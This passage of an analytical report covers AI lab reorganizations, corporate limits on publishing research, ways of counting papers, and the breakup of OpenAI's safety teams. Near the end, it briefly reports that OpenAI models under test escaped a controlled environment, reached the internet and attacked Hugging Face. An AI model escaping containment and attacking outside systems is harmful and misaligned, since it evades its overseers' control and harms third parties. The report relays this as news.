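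Microsoft's public position is more positive but barely addresses these complaints. EconoTimes' *John Langford Says Microsoft AI Reorganization Clashed With His Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a September 14 update to the lab's page said AI Frontiers had joined Microsoft AI and would continue its research on agents and models there. The page named Ece Kamar as the lab's director. The update came out more than seven weeks before Langford's post, so it can't be a response to him.

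Langford called AI Frontiers "over", and EconoTimes points out that he may have meant either the group he helped found or the whole lab. He also wrote that every other founding leader seemed to have reached a similar conclusion. Both accounts could still be largely right. Agents are an important product for Microsoft, so agent research may well continue under new management while work on new model designs loses its leader and support.

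Langford is an unhappy former employee, and he had spent only about two months in the new division, which is a short time to get a new design into a flagship model. He also says compute was often a severe bottleneck before the move, when AI Frontiers was part of Microsoft Research, so his ideas weren't getting a full trial there either.

### Langford's example: a model that performs like one twice its size

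Langford cited his team's modified transformer as an example of what companies lose by giving up on research. He wrote that experiments at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, suggest that a variant of it might be comparable to a model twice its size. That would be worth an enormous amount of money, so it is worth checking.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes information up through a stack of layers, and the top layer produces a long list of numbers that reflects everything the model has computed so far. An ordinary transformer discards this list after using it to choose a token. The bottom layer starts the next step with only the chosen token, so the model may have to repeat some of the same computation.

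The design that Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe sends the list back to the bottom. The input for the next step is

W₁h × σ(W₂e)

where h is the list from the top layer and e is the list of numbers that stands for the chosen token. W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights that the model learns, σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. The token therefore works like a row of volume controls that decide how much of each part of h gets through. This adds less than 1% to the cost of writing each token.

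Training takes more compute. Normally a model can process every token of a training text at once, but here each step needs the result of the one before. Wang and colleagues got around this by running the whole text through the model, shifting the top-layer results along by one token, and running it again. They used these extra passes only for the last quarter of training, but their largest experiments still needed 1.28 or 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary training on the same text.

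Their models had one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 400-billion-token version that used less compute scored 71.8% after further training to follow instructions. A standard model scored 68.4% with the same amount of text and 70.1% with a trillion tokens. On a coding test, the new design scored 47.6%, compared with 44.9% for the standard model trained on the same amount of text and 50.0% for the trillion-token model.

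These experiments compare amounts of training text, not model sizes, so they can't support the claim about a model of twice the size. Support for that claim comes from ByteDance Seed's *Recycler* (2026), which presents a similar design and reports that it outperforms models with two to three times as many parameters. Langford's figure is at the low end of that range. The gains were largest in reasoning and mathematics.

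Other tests found much smaller gains. *Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well Microsoft's design, a standard model and the paper's own alternative predicted text they had not seen. At the smallest model size, Microsoft's design improved predictions as much as training the standard model on 1.18 times as much text. But the second pass over the last quarter of training also raised compute to about 1.25 times the original. Training the standard model for longer could have reached the same result with about 6% less compute.

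Xiong and colleagues' own design did better, with a gain equivalent to training on 1.38 times as much text. After accounting for the extra training, it was about 10% ahead of a standard model of the same size. When they allowed the standard model to grow as well, the two approaches were about equally efficient to train. They had an interest in their own design coming out ahead, though they used the version of Microsoft's recipe that performed best on their measure. They also tried a simpler form of feedback, modeled on ByteDance's. It improved predictions by nearly 50% more than Microsoft's did, so ByteDance may simply have found a better version.

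*Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) studies the same family of designs when a model trains on its text several times. The designs saved 48% of the compute in the best case, so a company can't count on saving that much.

Even if ByteDance's result holds for much larger models, it would cut the cost of training by 25 to 36%, rather than the half Langford suggested. A model half the size costs about half as much to train on the same text, but the extra passes in Wang and colleagues' experiments raise this to between 64% and 75% of the full-size model's cost. The cost of running the model for customers would fall by nearly half, which could matter more for a widely used model.

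| Work | What it compares | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Microsoft's design and standard models with more training text | Worth about 1.5 times the text |
| *Recycler* | ByteDance's design and larger models | Better than models two to three times the size |
| Xiong and colleagues | Microsoft's design and a standard model of the same size | Worth 1.18 times the text |
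| *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* | Similar designs and standard models, with repeated text | At most 48% less compute |

The idea deserved a larger trial, but the evidence doesn't show that Microsoft gave up a model twice as good. It should also have suited a flagship model program, because it adds two tables of weights to an ordinary transformer and researchers can introduce it when a training run is three-quarters complete. If Langford is right that nobody would seriously consider it, the obstacle was the managers' attitude to research rather than the difficulty of fitting the idea into the main model. Microsoft AI may instead have judged from the early results that the gain was too uncertain, which would have been defensible.

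ByteDance's version came from Seed, the group that builds the company's flagship models, so a flagship program can do this kind of research if its leaders want it to. The idea will therefore outlast Langford's team, though Microsoft may have to learn about it from a competitor.

### Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance

Chinese companies have reorganized their research institutes for much the same reasons. An industry insider told 覃 that the model itself was now the product, though research had not become less valuable. In the past, a discovery went through papers, patents and experimental code before engineers turned it into a product. Companies now want researchers and engineers to improve the same model together, without that delay.

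Alibaba's DAMO Academy once had laboratories for quantum computing, chips, satellite communications, self-driving cars and many other fields. Alibaba never settled the academy's purpose. According to a person who knew the academy, one of Alibaba's leaders wanted basic research and another wanted applied research. Around 2022, two Alibaba teams, M6 and AliceMind, were competing to build large models. M6 won and absorbed AliceMind, and the combined team became the core of Qwen. Several of the academy's best-known scientists left around then. The academy kept its name, but few of its AI researchers remained after the language and vision teams moved to Tongyi Lab in 2023.

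Qwen became one of the world's leading families of open models, so Alibaba got what it wanted from pooling its language and vision researchers. That success isn't evidence about the academy's other laboratories, whose work a language model couldn't take over. Moving into the flagship program also doesn't guarantee a lab stability. Alibaba rearranged its AI groups again in December 2025, March 2026 and April 2026, when Tongyi Lab became part of a business division.

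Tencent waited longer, closing AI Lab in March 2026. Its main model, Hunyuan, had begun as a joint project between AI Lab and the teams in charge of data and machine-learning software. 覃 writes that this arrangement had worked for earlier kinds of AI, but that a large model needs constant coordination between the people who handle its data, design, training and testing. Some of AI Lab's staff went to a centre for work with universities, where exploratory research might continue outside the Hunyuan program, but without ready access to the company's largest supply of compute.

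In June 2026 the head of multimodal models at ByteDance's Seed, which handle images and sound as well as text, also took over the Seed robotics team, according to short news items collected in DoNews' *字节Seed*. The company was recruiting a senior technical leader for robotics at the time. As at OpenAI, robotics came under someone responsible for more general models, but ByteDance kept a robotics team. In August it reorganized Seed again, into four new departments.

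字母榜's *哈萨比斯过河拆桥？诺奖项目背后的AlphaFold团队被拆散了* (2026) reports that ByteDance is also among the companies rethinking their AI-for-science teams. It attributes this to the rising cost of competition, which makes companies decide again which projects should get their best people and most of their compute. This argument differs from Kohli's because it implies that a science team can lose its place when the flagship needs the resources more, even if no general model can do the team's work.

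### When can a general model replace a specialist team?

The best example in favor of general models is mathematics, where Gemini overtook Google's specialist systems. A general model also spreads the cost of each improvement over many uses. If better reasoning helps with proofs, programs and robots, a company has good reason to work on reasoning instead of paying a separate team to improve each one.

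But a general model that matches today's specialist systems may still be unable to do what the specialists would have done next. Gemini can use AlphaFold, but biologists still don't know how to predict the changing shapes on Moult's list. General models also learn from specialists' papers, data and code, and use tools that specialists built. A company that ends its specialist teams may not notice a shortage of new work for years, because its models will still be relying on the earlier work.

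| Team | What a general model can do | What it would have to do to replace the team | Who can test this |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold | Use AlphaFold as a tool in research | Solve open problems such as changing protein shapes | Biologists, through blind contests like CASP |
| OpenAI robotics | Control robots in some tasks | Match specialist models on difficult physical tasks | University labs and robotics companies |
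| AI Frontiers | Provide a baseline for testing new designs | Find better designs itself, or make them unnecessary through scale | Mainly companies that train flagship models |

Once a company has broken up a specialist team, no one there has the job of showing that the specialist approach could do better. The managers who made the decision also judge the result, and they will mostly see what the general model can do, so evidence for the specialist approach has to come from outside the company.

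This should work well for proteins. CASP takes place every two years, laboratories determine the correct answers, and anyone can enter. The whole field will know whether a Gemini-based system starts to beat the specialist programs. The contest covers only the problems its organizers can score, but they don't work for Google and have no stake in its reorganization.

Robotics has no single contest with the same standing, but outside researchers can connect a publicly available model to their own robots and compare it with specialist models, as long as companies such as Figure keep making them. This comparison would become much harder if every company made the same bet as OpenAI, because nobody would be building the specialist models that might have performed better.

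New model designs are the hardest to judge from outside. University researchers can test them on small models, as Xiong and colleagues did, but the results differ widely and don't establish how the designs would perform in a model hundreds of times larger. Only a few companies can afford tests at that size. Microsoft is one of them, but Langford says the people best able to test his idea wouldn't consider it. If they don't, the evidence will probably have to come from ByteDance, which would need to publish its results from using the design at full size.

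## Publication rules and what counts of papers show

Outsiders will learn how ByteDance's design performs in a full-size model only if the company lets its researchers publish the result. Every large lab makes such decisions through publication review.

### How a paper leaves a company lab

A university researcher who finishes a paper can usually post it online the same day. At a company, the draft typically goes first to a manager and then to reviewers who look for trade secrets, inventions the company hasn't patented yet, and legal or reputational risks. They can approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it or refuse it. After approval, the researcher can put it online and submit it to a conference, whose referees judge the science. Most leading AI conferences meet once a year, so an extra month of internal review can make a paper miss its deadline and appear many months later.

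Google began tightening this process before it merged its labs. Reuters reported in December 2020 that the company had added a review for "sensitive topics" and had asked authors in at least three cases not to show its technology in a negative light. In February 2023, two months before the merger, Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to a Washington Post report that May.

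### The embargo at Google DeepMind

On April 1, 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had further tightened its publication rules. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) relays the newspaper's report that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and now required several approvals before publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* adds that the embargo covered work the company considered strategic.

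Managers refused some papers outright. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* mentions papers with sensitive information about Gemini and comparisons that made it look worse than its competitors. The lab also blocked some papers on weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. Those systems included OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

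Google DeepMind replied that it was still committed to advancing AI research while balancing its strategic and competitive interests. ITdaily reports that the lab acknowledged changing its policy but said it still shared a lot of research. So there is little dispute that the rules became stricter. Outsiders don't know how many papers the lab delayed or refused, or which of them it would have published under the old rules.

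Delaying papers lowers a lab's annual count only temporarily, so the embargo alone can't cause a lasting decline. Suppose a lab finishes 400 papers a year at a steady rate and starts holding a quarter of them for six months. It will publish only 350 in the first year, because 50 of the delayed papers will come out in the next one. After that the count returns to 400. If the lab instead refuses to publish a quarter of its papers each year, the count falls to 300 and stays there.

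Refusals can also distort the published record without reducing it much. If a lab publishes comparisons only when Gemini does well, its papers will make Gemini look better than it is, no matter how many the lab publishes.

One current researcher quoted by Xataka On could not imagine the lab now releasing the paper that introduced the transformer. Google published that paper in June 2017, and OpenAI released the first GPT model, which used the design, a year later. A six-month embargo would probably have delayed OpenAI somewhat. If Google had refused to publish the paper at all, the delay could have been much longer, since OpenAI would have had to invent something similar itself.

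Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the AI startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine the lab releasing projects as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. She may be too pessimistic about science projects, which reveal little about Gemini. But the lab had already become less open with AlphaFold. It published the paper on the third version in May 2024 but didn't release the code for academic use until November. A count of papers would record that work in May, when other scientists couldn't yet run the program on their own computers.

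The rules also affect researchers' careers, because they use papers to show other employers what they can do. An unnamed scientist called a ban on publishing "a career killer", and ITdaily reports that the restrictions led some people to leave.

Google has other ways to limit what its researchers tell the public. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) relays a Washington Post report that many DeepMind employees in London had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company, as a condition of their job. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. It isn't clear whether Google would or legally could enforce the agreement, but one employee thought it was meant to intimidate people. The agreement is one reason so much of the evidence about the lab comes from unnamed sources.

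### Rules at Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

Albergotti (2024) reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation* that top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and sometimes to stop publishing. Meta was the exception among the leading companies in early 2024, as it was still publishing its research and letting almost anyone use Llama.

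By the fall of 2025, Meta required stricter internal review of FAIR's work before release, according to six people cited in The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Some employees felt this limited their scientific freedom. LeCun considered stepping down that September, partly because Meta had made another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs.

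Consolidation probably contributed to the change at Meta. While FAIR worked apart from the product teams, its papers revealed little that rivals could use against Meta. Once Wang wanted FAIR's ideas for TBD Lab's training runs, the company had more reason to keep them private. Meta still let FAIR publish, though, and new versions of its vision models came out in August and November 2025.

The best-known dispute at OpenAI was about economic research. Landymore reports in Futurism that four people told Wired the company had become hesitant to publish research on how AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing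 Research*. OpenAI said it had only expanded the team's scope, as reported in CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

A reorganization came first here too. In October 2024 OpenAI broke up the group that included the economic researchers and put them under its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Cunningham left 11 months later. But Fortune (2024) reported at the time that people at OpenAI had already had problems over research they wanted to publish. Competition with other labs is also a poor explanation for this dispute, because a forecast of job losses could embarrass a company that sells AI models but wouldn't help a competitor build a better one.

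Anthropic told Albergotti in 2024 that it would publish all its safety research but hold back findings that made models more capable. One would expect this policy if companies lose little when rivals copy their safety methods. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish about their models, because they worry about trade secrets (Stan 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

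Langford criticized Microsoft, but not for secrecy. In 2026 the company let his colleagues publish their modified transformer, including the formula and the training cost, although a rival could have used both.

### How a merger can mislead a count

Suppose one lab publishes 300 papers a year and another publishes 200. They merge under the second lab's name and publish 420 papers the following year. Their combined output has fallen by 16%, from 500 papers to 420, but a count of papers under the second lab's name would show a 110% rise, from 200 to 420.

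Adding the two labs' totals still counts any joint papers twice. If the labs had written 40 of the papers together, the real number before the merger would be 460, and the fall would be less than 9%.

The rest of the field also keeps growing. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, an average growth rate of about 26% a year. This slightly overstates growth because one of the five conferences didn't take place in 2014. If the field grew by 26% in the year of the invented merger, a fall from 500 papers to 420 would reduce the merged lab's share of papers by a third.

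Real figures also depend on whether a company's labs are counted together. Sifted cites an estimate by the search startup Zeta Alpha that DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers in 2022, behind only Meta and Google. The estimate counts Google and DeepMind separately, so it isn't comparable with any later figure for Google DeepMind. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 612 papers from Microsoft Research Asia, 544 from Alibaba and 407 from the rest of Microsoft. Microsoft as a whole therefore has almost twice as many papers as Alibaba, unless many of them are joint work counted in both Microsoft entries.

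### The available counts

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful count by company in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, all with authors at five AI companies or six American universities. Most came from OpenAlex, a free research database, which they searched by institution ID. They divided credit for each paper among its authors, so a company that employed two of a paper's four authors got credit for half a paper. They also combined Google and DeepMind for the whole period, which avoids the problem in the invented example.

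On this measure, Google published 969 papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. Excluding Meta, Google's output fell the most between 2023 and 2024, in both absolute and relative terms. Strauss and colleagues suggest that Google may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons, and that DeepMind's change from a pure research lab to the home of Gemini probably also contributed. They show the yearly figures only in a chart, so there are no exact totals for the years before and after the merger.

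The fall in Google's count is suggestive, but the database also shows noticeably fewer papers from Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington. Lab mergers can't explain the declines at universities, and declines are odd in a field that was growing quickly. The database may have been slow to record recent papers or their authors' employers. If so, the same problem probably lowered Google's figure, and only the amount by which its decline exceeded the others' needs a separate explanation.

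Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", so they would have missed a lot of exploratory work in areas like robotics or reinforcement learning. But Google was moving people towards language models at the time, which should have produced more papers with those terms. A decline in such papers therefore fits secrecy better than a loss of interest in language models.

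The figures from Strauss and colleagues are very weak evidence about Meta. FAIR had about 1,000 employees, so 64 papers in more than five years is implausibly low, even with divided credit. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate the companies' research because they did not collect papers from Meta's website.

Industry's share of papers was already falling before the mergers, at least on one measure. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share whose acknowledgments thanked a company for funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They note that companies may have been publishing more through their own channels. Anyone who compares 2022 with 2024 without accounting for this earlier decline could blame the mergers for a trend that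 had already begun.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a company's paper. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020 had at least one author from industry. That is more than three times Gnewuch and Ruas's figure for the same year, though the two studies also covered different sets of conferences. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counts a paper if its first author lists the company as an employer or if the company posts the paper on its website.

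| Rule for crediting a company | Used by | Credit for a ten-author paper whose first author is the only one from the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any author works there | Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson | One paper |
| First author works there, or it is on the company's website | *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* | One paper |
| Share of authors who work there | Strauss and colleagues | A tenth of a paper |
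| Acknowledgments thank the company for funding | Gnewuch and Ruas | None, unless the authors mention funding |

### Whether companies work on fewer topics

Even in an accurate count, a paper on a new kind of network and a paper on a slightly better chatbot carry the same weight. *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) instead used the text of papers posted online to measure how evenly research was spread across topics and how different those topics were. It found that the diversity of AI research had stopped growing in the years before the study. Papers involving companies covered a narrower range of topics than university papers and concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and compute.

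Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argued three years later that companies were also influencing the direction of basic research. In a summary for MIT Sloan, Eastwood wrote that universities and companies had done roughly equal amounts of AI research until the early 2000s, but that companies now had more computing power and data, which also helped them hire talent. Many large companies still had semi-independent labs in the period these studies describe, so consolidation can't have caused the narrow focus the studies found.

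Newer research mostly agrees with them. Gnewuch and Ruas found that industry-funded papers cite other industry-funded papers more than other papers do, and cite fewer old papers. The first difference is only about 2%, however, and the second would be expected of anyone working in a fast-moving part of a field.

Jurowetzki and colleagues (2025), in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and have less impact after they moved from universities to companies. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) adds that the study covered 143,000 researchers and that the movers' papers also became less disruptive. The usual measure of disruption is

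D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of the works it built on, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the earlier works. If 60 papers cite only the new one, 20 cite both and 20 cite only its predecessors, D is 0.4. A high score means that later researchers treated the paper as a fresh start.

Disruption has been declining across science, which explains some of the decline among the movers. In another study in the same inventory, the share of papers with a positive disruption score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020. Jurowetzki and colleagues' data also stop in 2021, and Gnewuch and Ruas's in 2022. So companies' research was probably already narrower and less novel than universities' before the mergers, but we can't tell from these studies whether it has become more so since.

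### Following the researchers instead of the labs

A better study would follow individual researchers rather than lab names. It would start with everyone who published from Brain or DeepMind in, say, 2020 to 2022, and count their papers each year through 2026, wherever they worked. It would then compare them with researchers at firms that didn't merge their labs in 2023, matched by seniority, research topic and earlier publication rate.

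Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers in the merged labs went from 3.0 papers a year to 2.0, while similar researchers at firms without a merger went from 3.0 to 2.4. The merger's estimated effect would be a loss of 0.4 papers a year, the drop of 1.0 in the merged labs minus the drop of 0.6 at the other firms. A simple before-and-after comparison would overestimate the effect as a loss of 1.0.

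The matching has to account for each person's trend as well as their average. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) used professors' output before they changed universities to predict what they would publish afterward. Their output mostly stayed close to the prediction. Professors who moved to a more prestigious university published more than before, but less than predicted from their earlier growth. Comparing only their averages before and after the move would have made an increase that began at the old university look like an effect of the new one.

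Nobody appears to have done such a study of the Google merger or of Meta's changes to FAIR. The closest research follows people from universities into companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US employment records. According to a summary from the Becker Friedman Institute, people who moved permanently to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year and filed 530% more patents.

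People who join a company may differ from those who stay, for example because they care less about publishing. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, dealt with this by comparing authors whose papers a leading conference accepted with similar authors whose papers it rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Those who moved then published less, an estimated loss to the public of about 1,000 AI papers a year, plus 2,000 in other areas of computer science.

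These results show that a person can publish much less after joining a company than before. They don't predict the effect of a merger, because the researchers at Brain and DeepMind already worked for a company.

It would also be hard to find a comparison group for a merger study. Most large AI firms became more secretive after ChatGPT, so comparing Google with them would measure only what the merger added to that general change. Google Research staff who stayed outside Google DeepMind would be a useful second group because they had the same employer and many of the same company rules, although they worked on different subjects. The study should also keep tracking people after they leave, because if they start publishing again at a university or a startup, the merger will have reduced Google's output of papers by more than it reduced the world's.

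### Fewer papers, or less research?

If such a study did find a decline, there could be three explanations, each of which should leave different evidence: companies were doing less exploratory research, they were doing the same research but keeping it secret, or they had moved researchers to building models.

| Explanation | What else one would expect to see |
| --- | --- |
| Less exploratory research | Patents and demonstrations in exploratory areas decline along with papers |
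| The same research kept secret | Patents and demonstrations continue, and some papers appear late |
| Researchers moved to model building | Their names appear on reports about the flagship model, and they stop publishing on their old topics |

The evidence of secrecy is strongest at Google, because the company acknowledged changing its publication rules. For example, Google DeepMind published a full research paper on its first Genie world model in 2024, but announced Genie 2 and Genie 3 in blog posts without papers. Anyone counting papers would have thought this research was ending just as it was progressing fastest. The wider industry has also become more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes a study that found AI companies withholding key information.

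Some researchers also moved to model building, like the AlphaFold authors who joined Google's coding group. Each Gemini technical report lists more than a thousand contributors but counts as one paper, so someone who spends a year on the model may get credit for only a tiny share of one publication. The contributor lists could help identify who moved, but they don't distinguish people who joined full-time from people who helped for a week.

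There is much less evidence that Google's exploratory research itself shrank. A decline would be easiest to see in areas where the company has little reason for secrecy, such as mathematics or weather forecasting, because stricter review would be a less likely explanation for a fall in papers there. Researchers could also check patent applications, which the US patent office normally publishes 18 months after the first filing. Most of the applications Google filed in the two years after the merger are therefore already public, including ideas that its researchers may not have been allowed to publish in papers.

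## How safety teams were moved, merged and dissolved

Since 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft have split, merged and closed safety teams, usually saying that the work would continue. These changes make the teams much harder to follow from outside than their research. Safety research should be one of the easier kinds of corporate research to follow, because a company gives little away by publishing it.

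When a company closes a safety team, it can end the team's work or give it to other people, and the announcement may look the same either way. A company can also keep the team and enlarge it inside the flagship model program. Readers can distinguish these outcomes by finding out who is responsible for the work afterward and whether they have the staff and compute to do it.

### OpenAI's promise of compute

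In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team's task, according to Fortune (2024), was to ensure that people could safely control future superhuman AI systems. The team gave itself four years to do this. It planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person and then run it on a very large scale, so it needed a lot of compute.

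In its best-known experiment, from December 2023, the team used a small model, GPT-2, to train the much more capable GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. On language tasks, the resulting model performed roughly as well as GPT-3.5, which was better than GPT-2 but below GPT-4's full ability.

Techyes' *Openai split its trust and safety team* (2023) relays a report that OpenAI had given up looking for a new head of trust and safety and was replacing the division with three teams. Safety Systems would work on the safe release of models, Superalignment on systems more intelligent than people, and Preparedness on safety assessments of new models.

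In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", spread over four years. That was much less than a fifth of what the company would have by the end of those four years. As a made-up example, suppose OpenAI had 100,000 processors at the time of the promise and tripled its supply every year. If the promise meant 20,000 processors for all four years, the team's share would fall from 20% to under 7% after one year and to about 2% after two. The promise could also have meant a fixed total of processor time, and the team might have used most of it in the later years.

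OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its compute, but the team got only about 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware, according to a New Yorker investigation summarized by Tech Brew. The team lasted ten months. If the promise meant a fixed set of processors, the team's share could have fallen from 20% to 2% only if OpenAI's compute had grown tenfold in that time, which is very unlikely. If it meant a fixed total amount of computing, a slow start wouldn't have broken the promise, but OpenAI closed the team with more than three years left to deliver it.

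### The end of Superalignment

Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Sutskever had led the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman the previous November, and that conflict may explain his departure better than anything that happened to the team. In explaining his own resignation, Leike complained that safety culture and processes had come second to products, as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He also wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

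OpenAI then dissolved the team and spread its members across other research groups, saying this would help it achieve its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, became the scientific lead for alignment. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

The work therefore still had a leader and some staff, but some of them soon left. Schulman went to Anthropic in August 2024. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He didn't think the departures were coordinated, and described them as "people sort of individually giving up". The figures are one former employee's estimate and include people outside Superalignment. If they are roughly right, OpenAI gave the work to a group that lost nearly half its members that year.

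The promise of compute was also harder to enforce once the team was gone. Its former members presumably had to ask their new managers for compute and compete for it with those managers' other projects.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were ready for AGI. Miles Brundage, who led the work, left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. He expected to have more impact at a nonprofit, with more independence and freedom to publish, and said OpenAI had offered to support that work. His departure was friendlier than Leike's, though he also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI.

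According to Fortune, the team's economists went to Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not specify where the other members would go. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the team, left about a month later, unsettled by changes at the company and by the loss of colleagues who had shaped its culture. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes a wave of senior safety staff leaving, many of whom cited the company's culture or a lack of investment in safety.

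An economist can finish a paper under a different manager, so economic research is fairly easy to hand over. It is harder to hand over the job of judging whether one's own employer is ready for AGI, because someone senior has to want the answer and give one person enough access to find it.

OpenAI had created another small team, Mission Alignment, a month before Brundage left. Altman announced it on September 25, 2024, the day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, said she was leaving. According to Platformer's *Exclusive: OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the team was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In early 2026 the company disbanded the team and moved its seven employees to other teams. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist.

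Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, describes the team's task in more technical terms than Platformer does: making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". Platformer's description fits a team of seven better, and it suggests that Mission Alignment was never a replacement for Superalignment. OpenAI confirmed the reassignments, and a spokesperson called them part of the routine reorganization of a fast-moving company. Achiam had left OpenAI by mid-August, about six months later.

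### Safety moves under research at OpenAI

In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, was leaving. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

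Chen explained the change in a memo quoted by WIRED, writing that OpenAI was "training models at a much faster cadence" and that much shorter release cycles had increased the demands on safety. A separate team that waits for a finished model has less time to test it when releases come faster. The faster schedule could also tempt a research leader to rush the tests, though Glaese's background in alignment may make that less likely.

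*OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Heidecke's departure followed the reorganization, but the timing alone doesn't show that Heidecke objected to it. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, became interim head of Safety Systems. By August 18, a spokesperson was calling Jain "our head of safety".

### The dispute over Preparedness

OpenAI started the Preparedness team in October 2023 under Aleksander Madry, a professor at MIT. The team tested whether new models could, for example, help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and worked out how to limit the danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the levels of ability at which the company has to add safeguards, the highest of which is "Critical".

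OpenAI's preparedness team did not have stable leadership. The company moved Madry to other research in July 2024 and was advertising for a new head at the end of 2025. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the job in February 2026.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its team preparing for catastrophic AI risks. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* adds that the decision came days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a controlled environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

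OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

The two accounts largely match on who does the work. In both, senior people handle separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts differ on whether these people still form a team. Scandinaro's new job fits the newspaper's version slightly better, because it covers only the implications of self-improving AI. But OpenAI could reasonably reply that Jain runs the team.

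OpenAI described the change as streamlining, and it came as the company prepared to go public. Under the framework, Preparedness ran the tests, a group of senior staff reviewed the results and advised, and OpenAI's leadership decided whether a model had reached a critical threshold. The Next Web overstates the team's power when it argues that a named team used to own that decision and no longer does. A more likely loss is a shared view of overlapping risks. For instance, a model that is good at both hacking and AI research might be more dangerous than it would appear from two separate assessments.

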